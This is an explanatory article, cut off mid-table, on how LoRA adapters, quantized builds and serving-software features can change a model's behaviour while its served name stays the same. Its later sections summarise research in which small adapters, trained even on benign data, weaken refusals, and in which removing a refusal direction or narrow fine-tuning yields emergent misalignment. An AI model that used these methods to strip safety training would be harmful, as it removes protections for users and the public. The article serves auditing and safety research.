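# How adapters and quantized copies change a model's behaviour while its name stays the same

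## What are adapters and quantized copies?

A large language model computes its replies using billions of stored numbers called weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, and other people make altered versions, often by adding an adapter or quantizing. An adapter is a small file of extra trained weights that changes the model's outputs. Quantization stores the existing weights with fewer bits each, so the file is smaller and the model needs less memory to run. The published weights are the base model, and any version made by adding an adapter, merging an adapter into the weights, or quantizing is a derived copy.

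In a hypothetical case, an insurer's assistant answers customers' questions about claims. In September a customer asks about a leaking pipe, and the assistant explains how to file a claim. In October another customer types the same question, and the assistant replies that the policy usually excludes leaks. An engineer finds the same model name on both entries in the log. Perhaps a colleague loaded an adapter in between, or replaced the 16-bit weights with a 4-bit copy to save money. Neither change requires a new name, so the engineer cannot tell from the log which of them happened, or whether either did.

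### Weights and LoRA

Most of a language model's computation is multiplication. A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W (a matrix), and passes on the result, Wx. Each weight sets how much one input number contributes to one output number. "Full precision" refers to the original weights, which are usually 16-bit floating-point numbers.

Training every weight again for a new task produces a second file as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now the commonest kind of adapter. W stays fixed. Training produces only a change to W, and the adapter file holds that change as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted layer computes

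(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number the trainer chooses. A maps the k inputs to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to the d outputs. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

If W is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives 16 to 128 as the typical range of ranks. Hu and colleagues used a lower rank, 4, on GPT-3 and adapted only two kinds of matrix, which shrank the file for one task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would then take about 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

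The 0.78% figure measures storage, though, and is a poor guide to how much the adapter changes the model's behaviour. The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so it can change every weight in W. The low rank restricts only the pattern of those changes. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, so the same two matrices can have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the value of α.

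An adapter can stay in its own file while the model runs. In vLLM, a program that serves language models, one running base model can answer different requests with different adapters (*LoRA Adapters*, vLLM documentation). An adapter can also be merged into the base model by computing W + BA once and saving the result as ordinary weights, with no separate adapter file. The merged model has the same shape and size as the base, and it runs faster than the base with a separate adapter. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 24% more delay in generating text when the adapter stayed separate, though in a single run. Tran and Yu point out that each merged adapter needs a whole model, so the server can no longer handle requests for different adapters in one batch.

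### Rounding to a grid

Quantization is rounding. The simplest rule takes a group of weights, picks a step size s (the scale), and replaces each weight w with the nearest whole multiple of s. The file then needs only small whole numbers, the codes, plus one scale for the group. For b bits, *LQ-LoRA* (2023) gives the standard form, which comes to

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

code = round(w / s)

rounded weight = s × code

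To quantize the four weights (0.31, −0.12, 0.04, −0.70) to 4 bits, we divide the largest absolute value, 0.70, by 2³ − 1 = 7, which gives a scale of 0.1. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding to the nearest integer gives the codes 3, −1, 0 and −7. Multiplying the codes by the scale gives the rounded weights (0.3, −0.1, 0, −0.7), each within 0.04 of the original.

For the input (0, 1, 4, 0), the original weights give −0.12 + 0.16 = +0.04, and the rounded weights give −0.10 + 0 = −0.10. A program that answers yes when the output is positive and no when it is negative would change its answer from yes to no. Most of the error comes from the third weight, where a rounding error of 0.04 is multiplied by an input of 4 to give 0.16.

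A real layer sums over thousands of weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel. But a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a small error can change which one it picks. The rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

The scale matters as much as the number of bits. If the fourth weight had been −7.0, the scale would have been 1.0 and the other three weights would all have rounded to zero. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the common remedy, which is to divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its own block. The scales take up space too, so a "4-bit" file usually averages more than 4 bits per weight. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*,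 lists 4.50 bits per weight for one common format with blocks of 64 weights, and 5.00 for the same format with blocks of 32.

### Methods and formats

The names in this area mix two different things. Some are rules for choosing the rounded values, and others are formats for storing them. The rules first:

- Round-to-nearest treats each weight alone and takes the closest grid value, as in the example.
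- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022), in *GPTQ*, chooses the rounded values with approximate second-order information, an estimate of how sharply errors in the weights raise the error in the layer's output.
- AWQ starts from the observation that some weights matter much more than others, and *AWQ* (2023) protects those by rescaling their channels before rounding.

Then the formats:

- NF4 has 16 levels with uneven gaps. They crowd around zero, where most weights lie, and *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives one scale per 64 weights.
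- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point number, so its steps grow with the size of the value. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defines two versions and recommends E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, for weights.
- MXFP4 and NVFP4 store each weight as a 4-bit floating-point code. They differ in the scale: MXFP4 has one power of two per 32 weights, NVFP4 a finer 8-bit scale per 16.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and it comes in many types. Sagrista, in *GGUF quantization guide*, decodes Q4_K_M as 4 bits, a scheme with a scale per group (K), and a medium mix of precisions across the file (M).

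That last format mixes types deliberately. Qwen's documentation page *llama.cpp* explains that one file can store some weights in one type and the rest in another, which greatly reduces error but makes the file slightly larger. Kaya's Q4_K_M files used 5.00 bits per weight.

The rounding rule and the format vary independently. Kaya used round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ to write files in the same 4-bit format with the same bits per weight, and their rounded values differ. Quantizers that share a format and use similar rules can still produce different results. Li and colleagues audited the outputs of several NVFP4 quantizers, and no two matched bit for bit. A build is one particular quantized file, made by one method with one configuration. "The 4-bit version" of a popular model may be any of dozens of builds, and making another takes little effort. In the llama.cpp instructions that Debian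 distributes, a single command turns a 16-bit file into Q4_K_M.

Some developers quantize their own models before release. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in INT4, a 4-bit integer format. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025), Moonshot used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it, and reported all its benchmark results at INT4. Li and colleagues also treat DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as native MXFP4 models. For models like these, the 4-bit weights are the base model. In contrast, the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B in the same study is a file NVIDIA published of a model Meta trained.

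### Three ways to combine them

Many derived copies are both adapted and quantized. There are three common ways to combine the two, and each produces different weights. Q(·) denotes rounding.

An adapter can run at 16 bits on top of a quantized base, which gives Q(W) + BA. In QLoRA, the 4-bit weights stay frozen, the software expands them to 16 bits for each multiplication, and training changes only B and A. Because the adapter is trained only on the rounded base, it can learn to compensate for the rounding. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, trained an adapter largely for that purpose, to recover quality that a 35-billion-parameter model had lost to 4-bit rounding and to a shortcut in their serving engine. On the original 16-bit weights, such an adapter would still correct for rounding errors, even though those weights don't have them.

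In the second arrangement, the adapter is rounded separately from the base, giving Q(W) + Q(B)Q(A). Tran and Yu's serving software can store adapters in FP8, which halves the adapter data that the chip has to read, or in NVFP4, which nearly quarters it. But 6 of their 24 accuracy checks on such adapters failed.

The third way is to merge the adapter into the weights and then round the sum, Q(W + BA), so the adapter no longer exists separately. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) uses this form, with a scaling factor on BA, for a fine-tuned version of a vendor's 120-billion-parameter release.

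We can see the difference by adding a rank-1 adapter to the four weights from before, with A = (0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0) and B = 1, and keeping the input (0, 1, 4, 0).

| Version | Weights in effect | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision base with adapter | (0.33, −0.10, 0.07, −0.70) | +0.18 |
| Adapter on quantized base | (0.32, −0.08, 0.03, −0.70) | +0.04 |
| Base and adapter quantized separately | (0.321, −0.079, 0.03, −0.70) | +0.041 |
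| Merged, then quantized | (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.7) | +0.30 |

The base and the adapter are the same in every row. Quantizing the adapter made little difference in this toy case because its small numbers were rounded on their own fine grid. Merging the adapter into the base before rounding made a large difference. The adapter raised the third weight from 0.04 to 0.07, past the midpoint between two grid values, so it was rounded up to 0.1.

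Merging can also erase the adapter. Suppose only the quantized base is available, and somebody adds the adapter to it and rounds again. The weights (0.32, −0.08, 0.03, −0.70) round back to (0.3, −0.1, 0, −0.7), and the output is −0.10. Tran and Yu state the general rule that such a merge changes only entries whose update exceeds half a step. Half a step here is 0.05, and the largest update was 0.03.

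This happens to real models. Li and colleagues trained an adapter for the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B to sort bank customers' questions by intent. It scored 93.0% before the merge and 55.6% after a plain merge and requantization. Their explanation is that a quantizer rounds its input to the closest grid values, and when the base weights are already on the grid, the closest values tend to be the base weights themselves. A more accurate quantizer therefore tends to delete more of the adapter, though they found exceptions. Lin and colleagues measured the same erasure in the weights of their 4-bit model, where 34% of the adapter's effect survived in one matrix and 2% in another. In the model's scores for the next token, 18% survived, but that figure comes from a single prompt.

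Merging is slightly inexact even without a 4-bit step, because 16-bit numbers also have limited digits. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 adapted models, all at 16 bits. To pass a test fixed in advance, the two versions had to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and differ by no more than 0.02 on three headline rates. Only 3 of the 51 passed, with agreement ranging from 92.4% to 99.1%.

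*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states formally that fine-tuning and quantizing do not commute for a general high-precision adapter, so the order of the two steps changes the result. Some methods are designed to avoid this problem. QA-LoRA stores an offset for each group of weights, and the adapter changes only the offsets. *Low-Rank Ternary Adaptation for Fine-Tuning Transformers* (2026) writes out the merged weights and shows that they are still INT4. Scale-QLoRA, proposed by Li and colleagues, trains only the scales and leaves every 4-bit code unchanged. Another option is to include the rounding in training so that the adapter still works after it, and in Li and colleagues' tests this approach lost at most 0.2 points at the merge. The large losses therefore come from careless merging rather than from merging itself, but users cannot tell from a label like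 "merged, 4-bit" which procedure the maker followed.

### The deployed combination

A reply depends on more than the base model, the adapter and how they were combined. The deployed combination is the full set of things that produce the reply: the exact base weights, adapter, precision, prompt template, sampling settings and serving software.

The prompt template is the standard text that the software wraps around a user's message. It can change without anyone editing it. Llama's template, for example, includes a date, which Kaya had to hold constant to make runs comparable. Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's scores. Kaya always took the highest-scoring token, while NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which makes the choice partly random.

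The serving software matters because it determines how the arithmetic is done. vLLM's standard FP8 mode rounds the numbers passed between layers as well as the weights, while its weight-only FP8 mode leaves those numbers at 16 bits, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs. vLLM can also apply an adapter to only chosen parts of the model, so two servers with identical base and adapter files can run different models.

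The insurer's log has one field for all of this, the served name. This is the model name that a server accepts in requests and reports in replies.

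## How can the model change while its name stays the same?

The served name is a piece of text that the server doesn't compute from the weights, so it stays the same until somebody edits it. The operator (whoever runs the server) can change the base weights, the precision or the adapter without changing the name. Sometimes another party changes the files without the operator doing anything.

### A name set by hand

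vLLM's command reference lists an option, `--served-model-name`, that sets the name at launch. Without it, the served name is whatever the operator typed after `--model`, usually a folder path or the name of a repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model files. The operator can also give several names. The server then accepts requests for any of them but puts the first one in every reply and in the metrics it exports, so a client can ask for one name and get a reply labelled with another.

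The command that launches a quantized copy can give it the original model's name, as VESSL's copy of Kimi K3 shows. Kimi K3 is Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and most of its weights are in small sub-networks called experts. Moonshot released it in MXFP4, so, as with Kimi K2 Thinking, the 4-bit weights are the base model. VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* rounds the expert weights again, to INT4 with one scale per 128 weights instead of 32. This affects 247,296 of the 249,694 weight tensors. The launch command on its page loads VESSL's files but sets the served name to `moonshotai/Kimi-K3`, so anyone who pastes the command runs VESSL's build under the name of Moonshot's original.

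VESSL discloses the conversion and gives a good reason for it. On the same 16 chips, the new build produced 17.9% more output tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token fell by about a third. VESSL also compared the build's scores with Moonshot's published scores on four benchmarks. The build scored 0.6 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, 1.3 lower on MMMU-Pro, 1.8 lower on SciCode and 7.3 higher on AA-LCR, all within two standard errors. VESSL notes that its test setup differs from the one behind the published figures, and warns against reading the 7.3-point difference as an improvement. But the error ranges are wide. On SciCode the range is 5.8 points either way, so that result can't rule out a loss of several points.

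The page gives no reason for keeping the original name. The reason is probably convenience, since programs that already request `moonshotai/Kimi-K3` keep working without an edit.

The change is still visible on the server. The command is for SGLang, another program that serves language models. SGLang's model-information endpoint returns the path of the loaded model, and its server-information endpoint returns the launch arguments. An engineer could use either one to find VESSL's repository. Customers who see only the model's replies, or only a product built on them, usually can't access these endpoints.

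### What vLLM's model list contains

vLLM has a comparable endpoint, `/v1/models`, which lists the base model and every loaded adapter. Three of the fields matter here. In the current code, which vLLM publishes with its documentation, they work as follows:

- `id` is the name that clients put in their requests.
- `root` is the path or repository the server loaded the files from.
- `parent` is empty for a base model. For an adapter, it holds the name of the base model the adapter sits on.

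In the documentation's example, an adapter has the `id` "sql-lora", its `root` is a Hugging Face repository, and its `parent` is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

If the insurer's engineer had put the 4-bit copy in a new folder and kept the served name, the `id` would have stayed the same but the `root` would have changed to the new folder. A monitoring script that saved the `root` once an hour would have recorded this change, which the log did not show.

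The `parent` field is weaker evidence because it may be a declaration or a default, and a reader of the list can't tell which. Operators can declare an adapter at launch with a short JSON record, which can name the base model, or in the older `name=path` form, which can't. According to vLLM's documentation, the older form leaves the base model unspecified. In the code, however, the list shows the server's first served name as the parent if the operator has declared no base model, or has declared one that matches none of the server's own names. In both cases, vLLM doesn't derive the field from the base model that the adapter's maker trained on. If the served name is itself misleading, as with the Kimi K3 command, the `parent` field will repeat it.

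Tools built on top of vLLM can also make `root` less useful. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* describes how KServe, which runs models on clusters of servers, places each adapter in a folder under `/mnt/lora/` named after the adapter, then passes it to vLLM in the older `name=path` form. The `root` is therefore a local folder and doesn't include the repository or storage bucket the adapter came from. Two different adapters installed a month apart under the name "claims-adapter" would produce the same `id`, `root` and `parent`. The engineer would have to look up the source address in KServe's configuration, and could find an old address only if somebody had kept the earlier version of that file.

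### New weights in the old folder

Suppose the insurer keeps its model in a folder called `/models/claims`. The engineer merges an adapter into the weights and saves the result over the original files. The launch command still works because merging doesn't change the model's shape. The served name, which defaults to the folder path, and the `root` also stay the same.

The same thing can happen with a quantized copy. When the launch command names no quantization method, vLLM looks for one in the model's configuration file, so an operator can swap 16-bit files for 4-bit files without changing the command. This swap is easier to detect afterwards than a swap to a merged 16-bit copy, because the configuration file has a new entry and the weight files are much smaller. For a merged copy, the remaining evidence is the files' modification dates and, if somebody recorded the old digests, a change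 in those digests (cryptographic hashes that change if any byte of a file changes).

A server normally loads the weights into memory when it starts, so new files in the folder have no effect until the next restart, which may come weeks later after a crash or routine maintenance. An engineer who looks for a deployment on the day the behaviour changed will find only a restart. If several servers share the folder, each switches to the new weights when it restarts, so for a while two different models run under the same name.

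SGLang can also replace the base weights without a restart. An operator sends the path of the new weights to the `/update_weights_from_disk` endpoint, and the server loads them if the new model has the same architecture and number of parameters. A merged copy meets both conditions. SGLang's developers built this for training, so a team can save a new version to disk and evaluate it straight away. The endpoint accepts only requests that carry an administrator's key, which the operator must set when launching the server.

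According to SGLang's guide for reinforcement learning, the update request can carry a version label for the weights, but the label is optional and empty by default. In SGLang's example of a reply from its own generation endpoint, the metadata includes the field `weight_version` with the value "default". A team can tie every reply to a version if it sets a new label at each update and logs that field. If nobody sets the label, the field doesn't show which weights produced the reply.

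### Adapters replaced while the server runs

With adapters, the name that stays the same is usually the adapter's own. vLLM gives each adapter a name, which clients request as if it were a model, and replies include that name. The adapter behind the name can change while the server is running.

vLLM leaves runtime loading off by default. An operator turns it on with the setting `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, and the server then accepts requests to load an adapter from a given path under a given name. A second load under a name already in use normally fails with an error. If the request includes `load_inplace: true`, vLLM replaces the old adapter with the new one and keeps the name. The feature exists mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a training program keeps producing new versions of an adapter and swaps each one in without interrupting the server.

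In the code, the new adapter takes over the old one's internal ID. The server returns the same "added" message as for a new adapter, then logs the name and path and updates `root` in the model list. The list holds only the current adapter, so only the server log records both versions. If the operator saved version 2 over version 1, the path is the same and the two log lines differ only in their timestamps.

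| What the operator does | `id` | `root` | Remaining trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves a copy from a new folder under the old name | Same | New | Launch command |
| Saves a copy over the old folder and restarts | Same | Same | File dates, digest |
| Replaces an adapter in place from a new path | Same | New | Log line with new path |
| Overwrites the adapter's files and reloads in place | Same | Same | Time of log line, digest |

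Unloading an adapter and then loading another under the same name has the same effect as replacing it in place. This leaves two log lines, but the one for the removal contains only the adapter's name. Unless the server uses a resolver, requests that arrive between the two steps get an error, which is a useful clue that the adapter changed.

A resolver is a plug-in that finds adapters on request. When a client requests a name the server hasn't loaded, the resolver looks for a matching adapter, and vLLM loads it and answers. vLLM comes with one resolver for a local directory and another for Hugging Face repositories on a list the operator sets, and its documentation includes example code for Amazon's S3 storage. A customer's message could therefore load an adapter without anyone at the insurer deploying anything.

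Once loaded, the adapter stays until somebody unloads it or the server restarts. The next request for the name then loads whatever files the source holds. An operator can also run several resolvers, which vLLM tries one after another. If vLLM finds an adapter but can't load it, it logs a warning and moves on to the next resolver. So if the local copy on one server is damaged, the same name could refer to a downloaded file there and a local file on another server. The log line for a successful load gives the adapter's name and the type of resolver but not the path.

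vLLM's developers advise against all of this in ordinary production. Their documentation warns that runtime loading has security risks and restricts it to an "isolated, fully trusted environment". It also describes remote downloads through the Hugging Face resolver as insecure and not meant for production. The risk is easy to see, since anyone who can reach the loading endpoint can decide which adapter a name refers to.

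Commercial platforms offer runtime loading of adapters as a convenience. Anyscale's *Deploy multi-LoRA adapters on LLMs* explains how to serve adapters straight from cloud storage. Clients request them in the form `base:adapter`, where `adapter` is the name of the adapter's folder. This name is more informative than most because it shows that an adapter is in use. But it includes no version unless the operator adds one to the folder name, and if a server loaded new files from the same folder, it would serve them under the old name.

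Conversely, a request can name an adapter but get its answer from the base model alone. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, a system that spreads requests over many servers, has a troubleshooting entry for this problem. The recommended checks include whether the server that handled the request had the adapter loaded. If only some servers have it, the same question may sometimes get a specialised answer and sometimes a general one.

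KServe is stricter about adapter names than vLLM. It loads all adapters at startup and requires each adapter's name to be unique and different from the base model's. When vLLM receives a request to load an adapter, it checks the new name only against the names of other loaded adapters.

### The right adapter in the wrong layout

An adapter can have the right name, path and digest and still produce nonsense. This can happen with models that contain many experts, such as Kimi K3, because their adapters come in two layouts. One stores a separate set of thin matrices for each expert, and the other stacks all the experts into a single block of numbers.

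An operator can start vLLM in a mode that accepts both layouts (`--enable-mixed-moe-lora-format`) and must then declare which one each adapter uses. vLLM doesn't check the declaration against the file. If the declaration is wrong, the adapter loads without an error, but its weights go into the wrong places in memory and the output is garbage. The model list doesn't include the layout, so an investigator would have to look at the original loading request or the launch command. Outside this mode, vLLM ignores the declaration and takes the layout from the base model, and the adapter has to match it.

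### Adapters that apply only to some inputs

Some models, such as Granite Speech and Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, come with adapters meant only for certain kinds of input. The operator can register a default adapter for audio, and vLLM applies it whenever a request contains a recording, without the client having to ask for it.

Two requests sent to the same server a minute apart can therefore use different weights, even though nobody has changed anything. A typed question goes to the base model, while a recording of the same question goes to the base model plus the adapter. vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so if a request contains both audio and an image, and each has its own default adapter, vLLM applies neither. Attaching a photograph to a voice message could make the model handle the audio worse, and the user would find it hard to guess why.

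The request gives only the model's name. The reply may be more informative, since vLLM's code fills in the adapter's name whenever a request has an adapter attached. But in the documentation's example for Granite Speech, the adapter's path is identical to the model's name because IBM publishes both in one repository, so an investigator who looked up the source of each would find the same text. The reliable evidence that the adapter was used is the launch option `--default-mm-loras`, together with a record of which requests contained audio.

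### Names that point to new files

If a server downloads its model from Hugging Face, the repository's owner, as well as the operator, can change the files it loads. Each version in the repository has a fixed identifier called a commit ID. The repository also has branches, which are names that point to a newer version when the owner uploads new files to them. vLLM's `--revision` option accepts a commit ID or a branch name. If the operator leaves it out, vLLM uses the repository's default version, so a server started in October may load different files from one started in September with the same command.

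A commit ID in `--revision` fixes the weights, but vLLM has separate options for the revisions of the model's code and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Both use the default version if unset. vLLM also reads the generation settings from the model's files by default, so an update to the repository can change how the server samples tokens even if the weights stay the same. This is probably the easiest of these changes to miss, because the weight files will still match.

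Inference services also use names that can be reassigned. Nous Research runs a gateway to many models, and its model list pairs the name `z-ai/glm-5.2` with a longer, dated one, `z-ai/glm-5.2-20260616`. A customer who logs only the short name doesn't record the date, and the gateway could later attach that name to a newer release. The list shows the current pairing, so a customer can save it along with the replies.

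Programs that run models on a personal computer often use tags such as `:latest`, which work like branches. The interface documentation for ollama-proxy, a program that imitates the local runner Ollama, shows a list with each tag's modification date, digest and quantization level. These are the right fields to check for a change, but a digest is good evidence only if the software computed it from the file it runs. The proxy gets its list from an online service and has no model file of its own to hash. Its example gives Google's Gemini Pro a digest and a file format, as if it were a local file, and lists its quantization level as "Unknown".

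All of this shows how files can change while the name stays the same, but not how often owners replace published weights. A careful owner may well upload a new version to a new repository.

### Precision chosen by an outside provider

Many companies use open-weight models through an inference provider, which chooses the hardware and often the precision, or through a router, which passes each request to one of several providers. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes in detail how one large router does this.

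When a customer requests a model by name, OpenRouter by default considers every available provider of that model. It scores them on measured price, speed, reliability and a few other things, such as whether their tool calls are well formed. It then picks a provider at random for each request, weighted so that those with the highest scores get most of the traffic. The weights can change within minutes. A conversation stays with one provider as long as that provider still has the earlier messages in its cache, so a user who returns after a long break may get a different one.

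If those providers run different precisions, identical requests under one name can reach different derived copies. OpenRouter doesn't list precision as part of the score, but it may still affect which provider is chosen, because a quantized copy is cheaper and often faster to run, and default routing favours low price and speed. Customers can add `:floor` to a model's name to sort providers by price alone, and the model's published metadata remains that of the base model.

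OpenRouter discloses precision, so its customers are better placed than the insurer's engineer. The example in OpenRouter's *List all endpoints for a model* has a quantization field for each provider's endpoint. Customers can also restrict a request to particular precision levels, such as `fp8` or `bf16` (a 16-bit format), or to particular providers, and can turn off the automatic switch to a backup.

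The disclosure has limits. One permitted value is `unknown`, and the section on quantization describes no check that the stated level is correct, so a customer who wants confirmation has to test the replies. A level is also much less specific than a build. The original Kimi K3 would count as `mxfp4` and VESSL's version as `int4`, so the filter would separate them, but it wouldn't separate two INT4 builds made by different methods. The value `fp4` covers both MXFP4 and NVFP4, and OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization*, a page for its Python library, has no separate values for them.

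Some gateways give customers less control. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* explains that the company's gateway, Nous Portal, sets the routing for each model centrally and accepts no provider preferences from the caller. The company's agent software works with both OpenRouter and Nous Portal, but it ignores a user's OpenRouter provider settings when connected to Nous Portal. A team that switched from OpenRouter to Nous Portal and kept its configuration file could lose its provider restrictions without seeing an error.

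### Honest causes and concealment

The people who built these features and files mostly explain what they are for, which is direct evidence for honest causes. None of the following purposes requires deceiving anyone. VESSL wanted a faster model and published the measurements. vLLM's developers added in-place replacement for training, and they added default audio adapters because selecting an adapter for every request was tedious. OpenRouter spreads traffic to balance price, speed and reliability.

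Showing concealment requires evidence that someone knew the copy had changed and led customers to believe it hadn't. The documentation shows that an operator could hide a cheaper copy with the option that keeps old client programs working, but it contains no case of an operator doing so.

A customer can't tell from the name alone whether an operator chose it carelessly or to deceive. One operator might paste VESSL's command without thinking about the last part, while another might choose the same name to charge full price for a cheaper build. Both operators' customers would see the same model name in every reply. To show concealment, an investigator would need a statement to check against the facts, such as a contract that promises Moonshot's original weights when the launch arguments point to VESSL's repository. A provider that lists its precision as `unknown` has withheld a fact but hasn't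 made a false statement.

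## How much can an adapter change a model's behaviour?

An adapter can change much more than the task its maker trained it for. In published experiments, some small adapters have removed most of a model's refusals, and others have made a model give harmful advice on subjects that never came up in training. But on one recent model, the same kind of training changed almost nothing. So if the insurer's engineer discovers that somebody loaded an adapter in October, the answer about leaks may be the only change, or there may be others that customers haven't noticed yet.

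### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can weaken those refusals even when every example is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in their 2023 paper "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!"

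In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on 5 to 200 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each adapted model 50 harmful requests and measured how often it complied, using an automatic check that combined a search for telltale strings with Llama Guard, a classifier model. Even models that had complied with at most 10% of harmful requests before the training ended up with different rates. Lee and colleagues warn that tests of the original model usually can't reveal this kind of weakness, which appears only after someone changes the model.

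In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the loss from benign data as comparatively modest in small Llama and Qwen models. They also note that content moderation flags examples in some datasets that earlier work treated as harmless, so a few bad examples may explain part of the loss.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Its researchers trained rank-128 adapters for one pass through Dolly, another public set of instructions, and scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.30 and Qwen2.5-14B 0.20, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B was no safer, at 0.22. The paper calls these scores a substantial rise over the original models.

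Harmful examples do more damage. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training with only 10 of them left Qwen2.5-7B open to 72–79% of attacks. The same training left Gemma-2-2B refusing fewer than 30% of harmful requests. A company could easily overlook ten such examples in its own training data, though the ordinary examples around them might dilute the effect.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in their own tests that fine-tuning on purely benign samples can compromise a model's safety training. How well an attack worked depended heavily on the model and didn't simply rise or fall with its size. They also count the opposite failure, in which a fine-tuned model refuses requests it should answer. An insurer would care about these refusals too, since its customers have good reasons to ask about arson and burglary.

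There is good evidence that training a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, but how much it weakens them varies too widely for an operator to predict from other people's results.

### Why a small change is enough

This is partly because refusal seems to depend on a few directions in the model's internal state. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score that measures how much of that direction the internal state contains.

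Lee and colleagues computed such scores for 500 harmful requests and 500 ordinary instructions. In their four main models, the average scores of the two groups were about three standard deviations apart, even on prompts the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. They then removed a direction while the model was writing its reply:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Here h is the internal state, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), and v·h is the score. The subtraction sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of h unchanged. In four of the six models tested, removing at least one of the chosen directions clearly reduced refusals of harmful requests, while removing a random direction had little effect. The direction that worked differed between models, and some removals made a model refuse more.

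A rank-1 adapter can only shift a layer's output along one line, by an amount that depends on the input. Its matrix A turns the input x into a single number and its matrix B is a single column, so its contribution, BAx, is always a multiple of B. If refusals depend mostly on one line, a shift along it may be enough to change whether the model refuses.

This makes the effect of small adapters less surprising, but it doesn't prove that adapters trained on harmless data weaken refusals this way. Lee and colleagues also calculated a fragility score from each original model's internal state. Among the models that were safe at the start, the one with the lowest score complied least often after training on 200 Alpaca examples. The score would need many more matches like this one before anyone could use it to predict which models are safe to adapt.

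Another reason is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues found in 2024 (cited in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). An adapter that changes the opening from an apology to an answer may not need to change much else, because the rest of the reply follows from the opening and the base model already has the knowledge to continue it.

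The Dolly experiment fits this account. Its researchers repeated the training on copies of the models after pruning (removing) some of their weights. These copies scored 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15, compared with 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 without pruning. If the training had taught the models something new and harmful, pruning beforehand should have made less difference.

### Narrow training with broad effects

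Weaker refusals matter only when somebody makes a harmful request, but fine-tuning can also change how a model answers harmless ones. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it only on insecure code. For example, it suggested violence to somebody who wanted to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

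Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. Their training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix in the first section's example, a rank-1 adapter would hold 8,192 numbers, or one for every 2,048 weights. An adapter this small can still make a large change. When Rao and colleagues rebuilt the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, they set the scaling constant α to 256, so the model multiplied the product BA by 256 before adding it to the original weights.

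*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models, each fine-tuned on one of the same three subjects, gave misaligned replies. The researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside its training subject and collected eight replies to each question. The medical model gave misaligned replies 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the finance model 34.5%. Most replies were acceptable, so a quick trial could miss the problem. At a rate of 27%, a trial of three questions with one reply each would produce no misaligned replies about 39% of the time.

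The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained rank-32 adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets, 104 adapters in all, and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out any test question that matched the adapter's training subject. For each behaviour they measured

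rise = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaves on 20% of prompts before training and 60% after, the rise is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A rise of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with the last three columns in percentage points.

| Model | Rise in bad behaviour | Coherent replies | Capability | Refusals |
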